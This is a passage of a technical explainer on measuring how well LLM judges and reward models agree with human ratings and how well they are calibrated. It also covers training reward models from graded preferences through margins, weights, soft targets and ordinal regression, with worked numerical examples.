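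Preferences between responses to the same prompt can't establish that order, but comparisons across prompts might. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons improved their reward models, especially when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. One reason is that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify. In their simplest model of raters, doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%.

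However, the rater in these experiments was another reward model, which can score any response to any prompt. People may find it much harder to say whether a limerick is better than an answer about drug doses, and their choices could depend more on how they value the two tasks than on how well each response does its task. Even if they answered consistently, locating the acceptance threshold would still require either ratings or an outside option for raters.

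## Measuring ranking, agreement and calibration

Suppose a scale runs from 1 to 9, with 7 to 9 meaning good, and an LLM judge gives scores of 7, 8 and 9 to three responses that people labelled bad, normal and good. The judge puts every pair in the right order, so its rank correlation with the people's labels is 1, but it puts two of the three responses in the wrong category. A developer could still use these scores to pick the best response, but one who used them to hide bad responses would show all three.

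Researchers who grade essays by computer faced this problem before LLM judges existed. In *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015) argued that measures of agreement suit such systems better than correlations do. Developers still use both kinds of measure, and the best judge by one may not be the best by the other.

### Eight measures on four responses

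A person rates four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. A lenient judge rates each response one point higher. A muddled judge swaps the middle two ratings, and a flat judge gives every response a 3.

| Measure | Lenient (2, 3, 4, 5) | Muddled (1, 3, 2, 4) | Flat (3, 3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 100% | 83% | 50% (all ties) |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.8 | undefined |
| Exact accuracy | 0% | 50% | 25% |
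| Within-one accuracy | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Ordinal Krippendorff's alpha | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Ranked probability score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

*Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the person, with half credit for ties. *Spearman's rank correlation* is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. Without ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2/(n^3 - n)$, where $d$ is the difference between a response's two ranks and $n$ is the number of responses. The muddled judge ranks two of the four responses one place off, so its rank correlation is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Adding a point to all of a judge's scores changes neither measure, so the lenient judge scores 1 on both.

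Correlations can also be misleading when they pool responses to different prompts. In Landesberg's test, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of that in the reference scores lay between prompts, and the judge picked the best of four responses only 31.6% of the time. A developer who plans to choose among responses to one prompt should compute these measures within each prompt and then average them.

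*Exact accuracy* is the share of identical ratings. It treats an error of one point like an error of four, so the flat judge scores higher than the lenient one. *Within-one accuracy* also accepts ratings that are one point off. It is therefore nearly useless on a three-category scale, where a judge that rates every response "normal" scores 100%.

The *mean absolute error* is the average gap between the judge's rating and the person's, and it treats all steps on the scale as equal. It is 1 for both the lenient and the flat judge, although the lenient judge's scores preserve the full order of the responses and the flat judge's preserve none of it. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also reports the mean signed difference, judge minus person. This is +1 for the lenient judge, 0 for the muddled one and +0.5 for the flat one. The signed difference is useful because a developer can correct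 a constant error of +1 by subtracting it, but can't fix a wrong order that way.

### Agreement beyond chance

A high accuracy can be worthless when one label is rare. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, recalls that John Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 were 96.6% correct, while forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

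Here $P_o$ is the observed share of responses that both raters gave the same label. $P_e$ is the share expected if each rater kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random.

Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, however far apart the ratings are. *Weighted kappa* is 1 minus the average observed disagreement divided by the average disagreement expected by chance. Its quadratic version measures disagreement as the squared difference between ratings. The lenient judge's average squared difference is 1. Matching its four scores to the responses at random would give 3.5 on average, so its quadratic weighted kappa is $1 - 1/3.5 = 0.71$.

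Choosing the weights means assuming how far apart the rating categories are. If we use the plain difference instead of its square, kappa falls to 0.33 for the lenient judge and 0.60 for the muddled one. Albatarni and Elsayed, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, show that the quadratic version can also be unstable or misleading, depending on dataset size, class balance and score range.

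*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same form, $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prefers it to kappa and correlations partly because it can be used with missing ratings and different kinds of scale. The ordinal version defines the distance between two categories as the number of ratings that lie between them plus half the ratings in the two categories themselves, so the distance doesn't depend on the numeric values assigned to the categories.

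For the lenient judge, the eight ratings (four from the person and four from the judge) include one 1, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The distance from 1 to 2 is therefore 1.5, and the distance from 2 to 3 is 2. The average squared distance is 3.125 between the two ratings of the same response and 11.57 between any two of the eight ratings, so alpha is 0.73.

In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored the correctness of a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. All three agreed on 55.8% of the answers, and ordinal alpha, which accounts for the order of the scores, was 0.687. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters that treats scores as unordered, was lower because the raters often split between 1 and 2.

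Correcting for chance can produce a low agreement score when labels are lopsided, even if judges usually give the same label. Suppose two judges each mark 5 of 100 responses as bad but agree on only 2 of those. They give the same label to 94 responses, yet kappa is only 0.37 because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. If each judge marked half the responses as bad, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88. Because safety labels are often lopsided, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. The low kappa is still a useful warning in this example, because each judge accepted three of the five responses that the other marked as bad.

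Errors in the human ratings also limit how closely any judge can agree with them. Even a judge that always gave the true rating would disagree with a person who sometimes makes mistakes. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives ceilings on quadratic weighted kappa that researchers can estimate from any dataset with two human raters. A kappa of 0.75 is much more impressive if the ceiling is 0.8 than if it is 0.95.

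*An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* (Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that stays the same when the categories are renumbered in the same order and always improves when a label moves closer to the correct one. None of the established measures it examines has both properties. Mean absolute error and weighted kappa depend on the numbers assigned to the categories, while exact accuracy and rank correlations don't always improve when a label moves closer.

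Like ordinal alpha, their measure calculates the distance between categories from how often people use each one. In one set of 402 paper reviews, 193 are "undecided", so confusing "weak accept" with "weak reject" counts as a serious error. In another set of 376, only 3 are undecided, and the same confusion counts as minor. The measure doesn't assume equal steps between categories, but its distances depend on the dataset and not on how much harm the confusion does.

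### Scoring predicted probabilities

Some models output a probability for each category instead of a single rating. The *ranked probability score* (RPS) compares the prediction with the correct label $y$ at every cut point:

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(P(\text{label} \le k) - I(y \le k)\big)^2$$

$I(y \le k)$ is 1 if the correct label is in category $k$ or lower and 0 otherwise. The RPS is the squared earth mover's distance divided by $K-1$. Of the two classifiers that gave a good response a 40% chance of being good, the one that put most of the rest on normal gets 0.185 and the one that put most of it on bad gets 0.305. When a judge gives one rating with certainty, its RPS is its absolute error divided by $K-1$, so the RPS can't separate the lenient judge from the flat one either.

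Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, recommends the RPS for ordered labels but objects to its preference for symmetrical predictions. If the correct label is normal, a prediction of 30% bad, 40% normal and 30% good scores 0.09, which is better than the 0.1025 for a prediction of 45% bad, 50% normal and 5% good, even though the second prediction gives the correct label a higher probability. Galdran's alternative averages the absolute differences at the cut points and squares the result, which gives the asymmetrical prediction the better score, 0.0625 compared with 0.09.

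Galdran's alternative has a worse flaw, however, because unlike the RPS it is not a *proper* score, one whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. If all three labels are equally likely, a correct prediction of one third each has an expected score of 0.20 under the alternative, while predicting normal with certainty has a lower one, 0.17. A developer who selected models by this score would favour falsely confident models.

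### Calibration of category probabilities

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the responses with a predicted 70% chance of being good really are good. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by probability and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{mean prediction}_b - \text{observed frequency}_b\big|$$

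Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 responses a 90% chance of being good, and 75 of them are. It gives another 100 a 60% chance, and 60 of them are good. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.075.

A model can have a low ECE even if it can't tell better responses from worse ones. As *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out, a model that always predicts the dataset's average has no calibration error. If 60% of responses are good, giving every response a 60% chance of being good yields an ECE of 0. The RPS penalises such a model because it depends on how informative the predictions are as well as on their calibration.

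With ordered labels, a developer can check calibration separately at each cut point. Suppose a model predicts 10% bad, 50% normal and 40% good on average, and the true shares are 10%, 65% and 25%. The average prediction is correct at the cut between bad and normal, but at the cut between normal and good it overstates the share of good responses by 15 percentage points. The model might be adequate for a product that only hides bad responses, but not for one that shows only good responses.

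Edlinger, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes*, describe a more detailed check. For each cut point, they fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the true label is above it from the model's own log-odds:

$$\text{true log-odds} = a + b \times \text{predicted log-odds}$$

Good calibration means a slope $b$ of 1 and, with the slope fixed at 1, an intercept $a$ of 0. A negative intercept means the model is too lenient at that cut point. A slope below 1 means its probabilities are too extreme. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a predicted 95% corresponds to a true probability of 81%.

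Edlinger and colleagues used simulations to compare models of ordered medical outcomes, such as the severity of coronary artery disease. The proportional odds model often gave poor probabilities when the true relationships didn't follow proportional odds, even with a lot of data. A regression that ignored the order of the categories gave only slightly biased probabilities when proportional odds held. Edlinger and colleagues therefore generally recommend the unordered regression, though it needs more data. A team with few ratings may still do better with an ordinal model, but should check its calibration at each cut point.

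### Calibrated preferences without calibrated scores

A reward model's *preference probabilities* are calibrated if they match how often raters choose the higher-scoring response. For example, raters should choose it in 73% of the pairs for which the model predicts a 73% chance that they will. This is much weaker than absolute calibration. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so they can be perfectly calibrated even if an excellent response to one prompt gets the same score as a dangerous response to another.

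According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), uses such as safety checks need an extra calibration step to turn scores into probabilities. That step requires ratings. If the constants differ between prompts, a single conversion curve for all prompts can be right only on average.

Published calibration figures are often for preferences between two responses. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations with users, reports an ECE of 2.76%. It converts the gap between two scores into a probability with a logistic curve, fitted on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half. The result shows that larger gaps go with more reliable choices, but not that a given score means the same quality for different prompts, even though the model learned from ordinal labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* comes closer to testing absolute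 scores, because it computes the ECE on the labels good, normal and bad.

#### Reward models on RewardBench 2

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested the calibration of many reward models on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark in which most prompts have one correct response and three incorrect ones. It used the *Plackett-Luce model*, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two responses. The probability that a response is best is its strength divided by the sum of all four strengths. If a response with score $r$ has strength $e^r$, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08.

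Thies and colleagues pooled the four probabilities from every prompt, sorted them into ten equal-width bins and computed the ECE. They included all the Bradley-Terry reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard but left out the "Ties" category, where several responses can be correct.

Models with better calibration also tended to be more accurate, but ranking them by calibration didn't give exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The two rankings were most alike for safety and for detecting off-topic responses, and least alike for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip can make a mathematics answer completely wrong, so a model's confidence is less informative there.

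Accuracy and calibration can differ because accuracy depends only on which response has the highest score. Doubling all the scores in the example leaves the order unchanged but raises the top probability from 0.61 to 0.85. A model that gave all four responses equal scores would have an ECE of 0, since exactly one response in four is correct. Neither measure reflects the absolute level, because the test only involves picking the best of the four responses.

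The Ties category does test the distances between scores. A reward model earns credit if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. For a request to name a prime number below 10, the model should give 2, 3, 5 and 7 similar scores and 9 a much lower one.

Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on longer rankings. In an example from Thies and colleagues, all six orders of three items are equally likely. A model gives a probability of 1/3 each to one order and its reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. It correctly predicts 50% for every pair, but its probabilities for all six orders are wrong.

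### Correlation first, then kappa

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 LLM judges for agreement as well as correlation. The judges compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and marked each as wrong, partly right or right. Three human experts did the same, and their average kappa with one another was 0.801.

Han and colleagues first required a judge's scores to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' mean scores, and 36 of the 54 judges passed. They then compared each judge's average kappa with the three experts to the kappas between the experts. They accepted 23 judges whose kappa was within one standard deviation of the human average and 4 whose kappa was above that range. The other 9 failed, including GPT-4o, which had a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728.

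Han and colleagues justify the kappa test with a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation is 0.95 but its kappa is 0.45. Their results include no such judge. All 27 accepted judges had correlations of at least 0.826, and none of the others exceeded 0.823. Raising the correlation threshold from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same judges without the kappa test.

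This is probably because the task had reference answers and three clearly defined levels, so judges had little room to be consistently harsh. Correlation and kappa diverged more among the weaker judges. Qwen2.5-7B and Nemotron-mini-4B had nearly equal correlations, 0.670 and 0.671, but kappas of 0.532 and 0.615. The kappa test might matter more for open-ended responses, where standards are vaguer.

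The standard deviation in the test is also uncertain, because three experts form only three pairs. Han and colleagues note that a judge that agrees very closely with the experts may be more reliable than they are, or may miss subtleties that cause legitimate disagreement.

### What agreement guarantees about decisions

Viola computes the most a developer could lose by relying on an evaluator with a given agreement score. The loss, or *regret*, is the difference between the best available result and the result of the evaluator's choice. Viola computes the maximum regret for two kinds of decision: choosing the best candidate for each task separately, and choosing one candidate for all tasks. A candidate can be a model or a single response, so the first kind includes best-of-n.

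For separate choices, a correlation $r$ computed over all candidates and tasks guarantees nothing unless

$$1 - r^2 < \frac{2.92}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore compatible with the worst possible regret once there are 15 candidates. Viola examined 798 correlations from tests of translation metrics, small language models, reward models and methods for choosing neural networks, and 766 of them guaranteed nothing. These included all 70 from tests in which reward models chose among 32 answers. RewardBench 2 reports a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models as evidence that it can guide the choice of one, but with that many candidates even 0.98 would guarantee nothing.

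Pair accuracy gives a better guarantee, but it also weakens quickly as candidates are added. If a judge correctly orders a share $A$ of the pairs within each task of $K$ candidates, the regret can reach $(1 - A)K(K-1)/2$. With five candidates and 95% accuracy, that is half the scale. This worst case occurs when the few wrong pairs all involve the best candidate and the gaps are very large. Viola instead recommends a measure that accounts for the size of the gaps, the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each candidate, it finds the largest true gap to any other candidate that the judge puts in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps.

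These are worst cases, and ordinary evaluators do much better. In simulations with small random errors, the correlation's bound was up to 180 times the actual regret. In the reward-model tests, pair accuracy tracked low regret most closely, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the pooled correlation and 0.66 for the mean maximum rank violation. A developer choosing a reward model for best-of-n can therefore still learn a lot from pair accuracy within prompts.

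When choosing one model for all tasks, however, the sizes of the gains and losses matter, as in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of medical questions and 40% of limericks, and model B on 60% and 50%. A is better on average, 65% to 55%. An evaluator that estimates 62% and 20% for A, and 60% and 50% for B, orders the models correctly on both tasks but gives B the higher average. Choosing B would lower the average success rate by 10 percentage points.

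Viola proves that no measure based only on the order within each task can rule out such losses in general. In one robotics test, a loss of 52 points was possible even with a perfect order on every task, while a pooled correlation of 0.785 ruled out any loss. The pooled correlation helped because it depends on levels across tasks, which also makes it misleading for best-of-n. Viola recommends publishing the full tables of true results and evaluator scores or, failing that, the mean maximum rank violation together with each model's true and estimated averages. The true averages also show whether the best model is good enough to use, which a regret of zero does not.

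## Learning from degrees of preference

Plain preferences don't record how much better one response is than another. *Graded preferences* record some of this, because the rater also chooses a phrase such as "slightly better". *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open language models, describes a scale with four grades: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave raters three grades, from "slightly better" to "much better", and no way to declare a tie.

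Degrees of preference seem to reflect how much two responses differ in quality. The HelpSteer2 raters scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and their graded preferences, coded from −3 to 3, correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. About 58% of slight preferences came with a difference of one point, and 93% of strong ones with a difference of three or four. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the preferences added detail that the ratings lacked. The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because the same people scored the responses just before comparing them.

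Raters agreed only moderately, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.49. Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.88 by keeping the three most similar judgements of each pair, discarding pairs on which even those three were far apart, and dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero. Much of the rise is automatic because the procedure selects for agreement.

### Margins, weights and soft targets

Let $d$ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$. Developers have adjusted it for the grade by adding a margin $m$, a weight $w$ or a soft target probability $p$:

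$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(d - m), \qquad L_{\text{weight}} = -w\log\sigma(d)$$

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The numbers are set by hand. Meta tried two sets of margins, and Wang and colleagues introduced the weights. Afsharrad and colleagues trace soft targets to a 2024 report by Apple and give the probabilities below as an example.

| Grade | Small margin | Large margin | Weight | Soft target |
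|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly (or much) better | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | not used | 0.65 |

A margin of 3 raises the loss for a score gap of 1 from 0.31 to 2.13, so training keeps widening the gap. But the margin sets no upper limit. If a reward model scores a "slightly better" pair 10 points apart, the loss is almost zero and training does little to narrow the gap. Meta found that margins pushed scores towards two extremes, more so with the larger set of margins, and warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes.

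A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times in the training data. If all raters agree on the winner, the weight affects how fast training widens the score gap but doesn't set a target size for it. If raters disagree, the weight can change which response ranks first. Suppose 70% of raters call A slightly better, with a weight of 1, and 30% call B much better, with a weight of 3. The weights add up to 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B, so the best-fitting value of A's score minus B's is log(0.7/0.9), or about −0.25, and B ranks first. If "much better" had a weight of 2, A would rank first.

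With soft targets, the probability p chosen for each grade determines its target gap d. The loss is lowest when σ(d) equals p, which happens at gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62 for the four grades in the table.

The benefits of margins and weights have been small. On Meta's own test set, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. The large margins helped most on "significantly better" pairs (79.1% to 80.7%) and slightly reduced accuracy on "negligibly better" ones. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Graded labels may also become less informative as models improve. During the Llama 2 project, the share of "negligibly better" pairs rose sharply because raters were increasingly choosing between two good responses.

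Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. The plain and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the weighted loss scored 92.7%. A model trained by least squares on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0%, and further training with the weighted loss raised its score to 93.7%. When they used the grades to train a language model directly with DPO, the three losses scored nearly the same on Arena-Hard (52.8% for plain, 52.6% for margin and 52.9% for weighted, each with an uncertainty of about three points).

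### Ties and the Rao-Kupper model

The margin loss does not correspond to a probability model of raters' choices. If σ(d − m) were the probability that a rater chooses a response, two equally good responses (d = 0) with a margin m of 3 would each win 4.7% of the time, leaving 90.5% of the judgements unaccounted for.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe a model from 1967 by the statisticians Rao and Kupper that fills this gap with ties. Let $d$ now be $r(A) - r(B)$, whichever response wins, and let $\eta$ be the smallest difference a rater can notice:

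$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d - \eta), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d - \eta)$$

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With η at 0.5, two responses with equal scores tie 24% of the time. If A scores 1 point higher, A wins 62% of the time, B wins 18% of the time, and they tie 20% of the time. The Rao-Kupper model is the simplest case of ordinal regression on a score gap, with three ordered categories (B wins, tie, A wins) and cut points at −η and η. Setting η to 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model.

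A later model by Davidson makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths. When ties are excluded, the odds of A beating B are the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. The Rao-Kupper model makes these odds more lopsided, at 3.4 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1 in the example above.

Neither model fits Chatbot Arena's ties well with a single tie parameter. Ameli and colleagues found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. When they let the parameter vary between pairs of language models, computing it from a few numbers for each language model, the errors fell about a hundredfold. The smallest difference that raters notice therefore seems to depend on what they are comparing, so methods that use one set of cut points for all pairs may fit poorly.

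### Ordinal regression on the score gap

Afsharrad and colleagues extend the same idea to grades by applying ordered logit to the gap $d$ instead of the score of a single response. Three grades in each direction and a middle category make seven labels, separated by six cut points, which training learns from the data. For "A slightly better", whose range runs from $\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_2$, the probability is

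$$P(A \text{ slightly better}) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - d) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - d)$$

With cut points at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and a true gap of 1, the probabilities are:

| Label | Range of perceived gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B much better | below −3 | 0.018 |
| B better | −3 to −1.5 | 0.058 |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.107 |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.195 |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.245 |
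| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.258 |
| A much better | above 3 | 0.119 |

The negative log-likelihood for "A slightly better" is 1.41 at a score gap of 1 and 9.0 at a gap of 10, so minimizing it shrinks a gap that is too large, whereas minimizing the margin loss does not.

Choosing the label whose range contains the gap can give a different label from choosing the most probable one, though Afsharrad and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent. For example, a gap of 1 lies in the range for "slightly better", but the most probable label is "better" because its range is wider.

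#### Symmetry

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the gap. If the order of the responses doesn't affect raters, the labels should reverse too, and Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the cut points must then be mirror images. At a gap of $d$, the probability of "A much better" is $\sigma(d - \zeta_3)$. At a gap of $-d$, the probability of "B much better" is $\sigma(\zeta_{-3} + d)$. These are equal only if $\zeta_{-3} = -\zeta_3$, and the same argument applies to each inner pair of cut points. The symmetric version therefore learns three cut points instead of six.

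The symmetry assumption isn't quite true of the HelpSteer2 data, where raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Only a reading-order effect would violate the symmetry.

#### Training and the penalty on cut points

Once a network fits the training labels, scaling up the scores and cut points together lowers the loss further, so Afsharrad and colleagues penalise large cut points. In their training runs without the penalty, the scores and cut points kept growing, especially the outermost cut points.

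Their training procedure repeats four steps for each batch of pairs:

1. Score both responses and subtract to get the gap.
2. Build the positive cut points in increasing order and mirror them to get the negative ones.
3. Compute the loss and add a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared cut points.
4. Update the network and the cut points together, with a much higher learning rate for the cut points.

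The penalty applies only to the cut points, but it also limits the scores, because the loss rises when a score gap exceeds its range. The top grade has no upper cut point, so its gaps could keep growing, but the scores settled within a few points of zero. With a weak penalty, the cut points stayed stable for periods and then jumped, and the researchers excluded versions of the model saved during these jumps. The method still needs one hand-set number, λ, which they tuned separately for each model and dataset.

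### How well the ordinal model predicts order

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three small language models as reward models on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. They tested the models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which also measures reward models' accuracy on pairs. The table compares the symmetric ordinal model with the best of the margin, weighted and soft-target losses in each case. All figures are percentages.

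| Training data and model | RM-Bench: best other loss | RM-Bench: ordinal | RewardBench: best other loss | RewardBench: ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | **65.7** (margin) | 65.1 | 80.2 (margin) | **84.3** |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 63.0 (weight) | **64.7** | **80.0** (weight) | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 62.7 (soft) | **63.7** | **80.7** (soft) | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 67.3 (weight) | **67.6** | 80.5 (soft) | **80.7** |
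| HelpSteer3, Mistral | **62.0** (margin) | 60.1 | **75.6** (weight) | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 60.9 (margin) | **61.5** | 73.0 (weight) | **76.4** |

The ordinal model scored higher than the best of the other losses in 7 of the 12 comparisons. This is a demanding test, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which of the other losses would do best. The symmetric ordinal model averaged 71.1% over all 12, compared with 69.4% for weights, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft targets.

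The other two ordinal versions did worse than both weights and margins. The version with six independent cut points averaged 67.6%, and one trained with the all-threshold loss averaged 68.0%. Afsharrad and colleagues take the success of the symmetric version as evidence that people's preferences are symmetric. But the version with independent cut points adds only three numbers to a network with billions, so it is surprising that it scored 3.5 points lower than the symmetric one. Each result also comes from a single random seed, so some of the difference may be chance.

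Their experiments with corrupted labels give a rough idea of how much results vary. The Llama model scored 82.8% on RewardBench when 25% of the labels were moved by one step, 82.9% at 50%, 80.8% at 75% and 84.6% at 100%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. More corruption should not raise the score, so the rise from 80.8% to 84.6% is probably noise, and it is larger than most of the gaps in the table.

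Moving every label had little effect because each one moved up or down at random and the errors largely cancelled out. The moves were also only one step, so "A slightly better" could become "about equal" or "A better", but never "B better". Afsharrad and colleagues call this a systematic shift, but they didn't test a rater who always exaggerates. Replacing labels with completely random ones lowered the score more, to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced and 75.7% with half.

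### How well it predicts the grade

On the HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, the symmetric model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the figures were about 55% and 85%. These results differ too much for either to be quoted alone. The lower accuracy on HelpSteer2 was partly due to overfitting, since the model predicted 60.2% of its training labels exactly.

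Afsharrad and colleagues also asked whether a developer could train a reward model with one of the older losses and fit the cut points afterwards:

| Method | Exact | Within one step | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss, cut points fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Margin loss, cut points fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft targets, cut points fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
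| Ordinal model, trained jointly | **29.7%** | **72.5%** | **1.06** |

They conclude that joint training is essential, but the comparison in the table is weaker evidence for this than it appears. In the full HelpSteer2 dataset, about 22% of pairs have an average preference of zero and another 33% are one step away. If the test set is similar, always answering "about equal" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one step about 55% of the time, better than all three older losses. The jointly trained model beats this constant guess, but not by a wide margin.

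The later fitting also used the pairs the reward models were trained on. Networks often produce larger score gaps on pairs they were trained on than on new ones, so cut points that suit the training gaps can be wrong for new gaps. With the margin loss, accuracy within one step fell from 77.8% on the training pairs to 48.7% on the test pairs. Fitting the cut points on pairs held out from training would have been a fairer test and would take a developer little extra work.

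#### Smaller error margins

Afsharrad and colleagues report that their ordinal model makes much less severe mistakes than a plain Bradley-Terry model. On RewardBench, with Llama and HelpSteer2, the ordinal model misordered 282 pairs and the plain model misordered 433. In the pairs each model misordered, the wrong response outscored the right one by an average of 0.50 points for the ordinal model and 3.83 for the plain model.

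The 87% figure depends on the unit of the scores, unlike the 35% drop in the number of errors, because halving all of a model's scores would halve its error margins and leave every ranking unchanged. The paper compares the raw gaps without rescaling them, even though the penalty on the cut points holds down the ordinal model's scores and the plain loss has no such limit.

The figure has some meaning because both models nominally express scores relative to logistic noise with the same spread. On that scale, a gap of 3.83 in favor of the wrong response means 98% confidence in it, and a gap of 0.50 means 62%. But a model that is less confident about all pairs, including those it orders correctly, would show the same improvement. Dividing each model's error margins by its typical gap on correctly ordered pairs would show whether the improvement is more than a general drop in confidence.

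### Grades as probabilities

Liu and colleagues take a different approach in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They treat each grade as a number $Z$ between 0 and 1. "Slightly better" might mean a 60% preference, and a tie means 50%. Their central assumption, *marginal unbiasedness*, is that the average grade for a pair equals the Bradley-Terry probability:

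$$E[Z \mid x, A, B] = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big)$$

Individual raters can be wrong as long as their errors average out. Liu and colleagues justify this with the "wisdom of the crowd". The idea goes back to Francis Galton's 1907 article "Vox Populi", which found that a crowd's combined guesses at the weight of an ox were very accurate.

If the assumption holds, the soft-target loss with $p = Z$ has the same expected value as the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so it leads to the same scores when data are unlimited. It helps when data are limited. By the main theorem, finer grades reduce the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how easily a family of models can fit random noise and appears in upper bounds on their error on new data.

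A simple calculation shows why finer grades help. Anyone can turn a grade into a plain preference by flipping a biased coin that picks A with probability $Z$. Under marginal unbiasedness, the result has exactly the distribution of an ordinary preference, so a plain preference is equivalent to a grade with extra noise from the coin:

$$\text{Var}(\text{preference}) = \text{Var}(Z) + E[Z(1 - Z)]$$

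If the true probability that one response is preferred to another is 0.7 and raters split evenly between grades of 0.6 and 0.8, the grades have a variance of 0.01, while plain preferences have a variance of 0.21. When two responses are equally good, a rater who must choose one adds noise whichever they pick, and a "tied" option removes that noise.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, finer grades produced better reward models, both on data like the training data and on different data. Including some tied pairs also helped. Wang and colleagues instead forced raters to pick a winner, then discarded the 22% of pairs whose ratings averaged zero because such pairs might add noise. Under marginal unbiasedness, those pairs are informative because they show that the two responses' scores should be close.

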